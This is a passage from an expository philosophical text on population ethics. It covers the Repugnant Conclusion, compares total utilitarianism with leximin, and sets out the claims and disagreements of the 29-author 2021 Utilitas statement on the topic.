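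This makes the extended result robust, but also less relevant to Parfit's objection. Under total utilitarianism, a vast number of tiny benefits outweighs everything else, whereas under leximin one tiny benefit is enough if it goes to the worst-off person. Someone may object to the first but not the second, so the fact that every theory has one defect or the other doesn't show that the first is acceptable.

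### The statement by 29 authors

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021, *Utilitas*) presents a more cautious version of this position. Its 29 authors, who include Asheim, Spears, Stefánsson, Budolfson, Pivato and Cato, agree on three claims.

- Implying the Repugnant Conclusion isn't enough to make a theory inadequate.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.
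- Other properties of theories matter and may prove decisive.

They take no position on the Repugnant Conclusion or on whether avoiding it is desirable. Asheim and Zuber could therefore sign without giving up rank-discounting, which they designed to avoid the conclusion.

The authors disagree about the reasons. Some distrust the intuition, because we can't grasp very large numbers, may imagine ourselves among the people in the smaller population, or may mistake lives barely worth living for bad ones. Some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. Others think the enormous population could never exist, so a theory might imply the conclusion without recommending anything repugnant in practice. A further argument is that "a life worth living" may have no clear meaning until we decide how to rank populations.

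The statement doesn't endorse order, continuity or same-number Pareto, so it isn't evidence of agreement on them. It also leaves open whether someone who still finds the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable should reject completeness. Zuber and colleagues end by noting that Parfit came to call it a "mistake" to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible. By that standard, a critic of these theorems needs an independent reason to doubt a premise. The case of the artist and the banker gives a reason to doubt completeness, since it makes gaps in a ranking plausible without mentioning population size.
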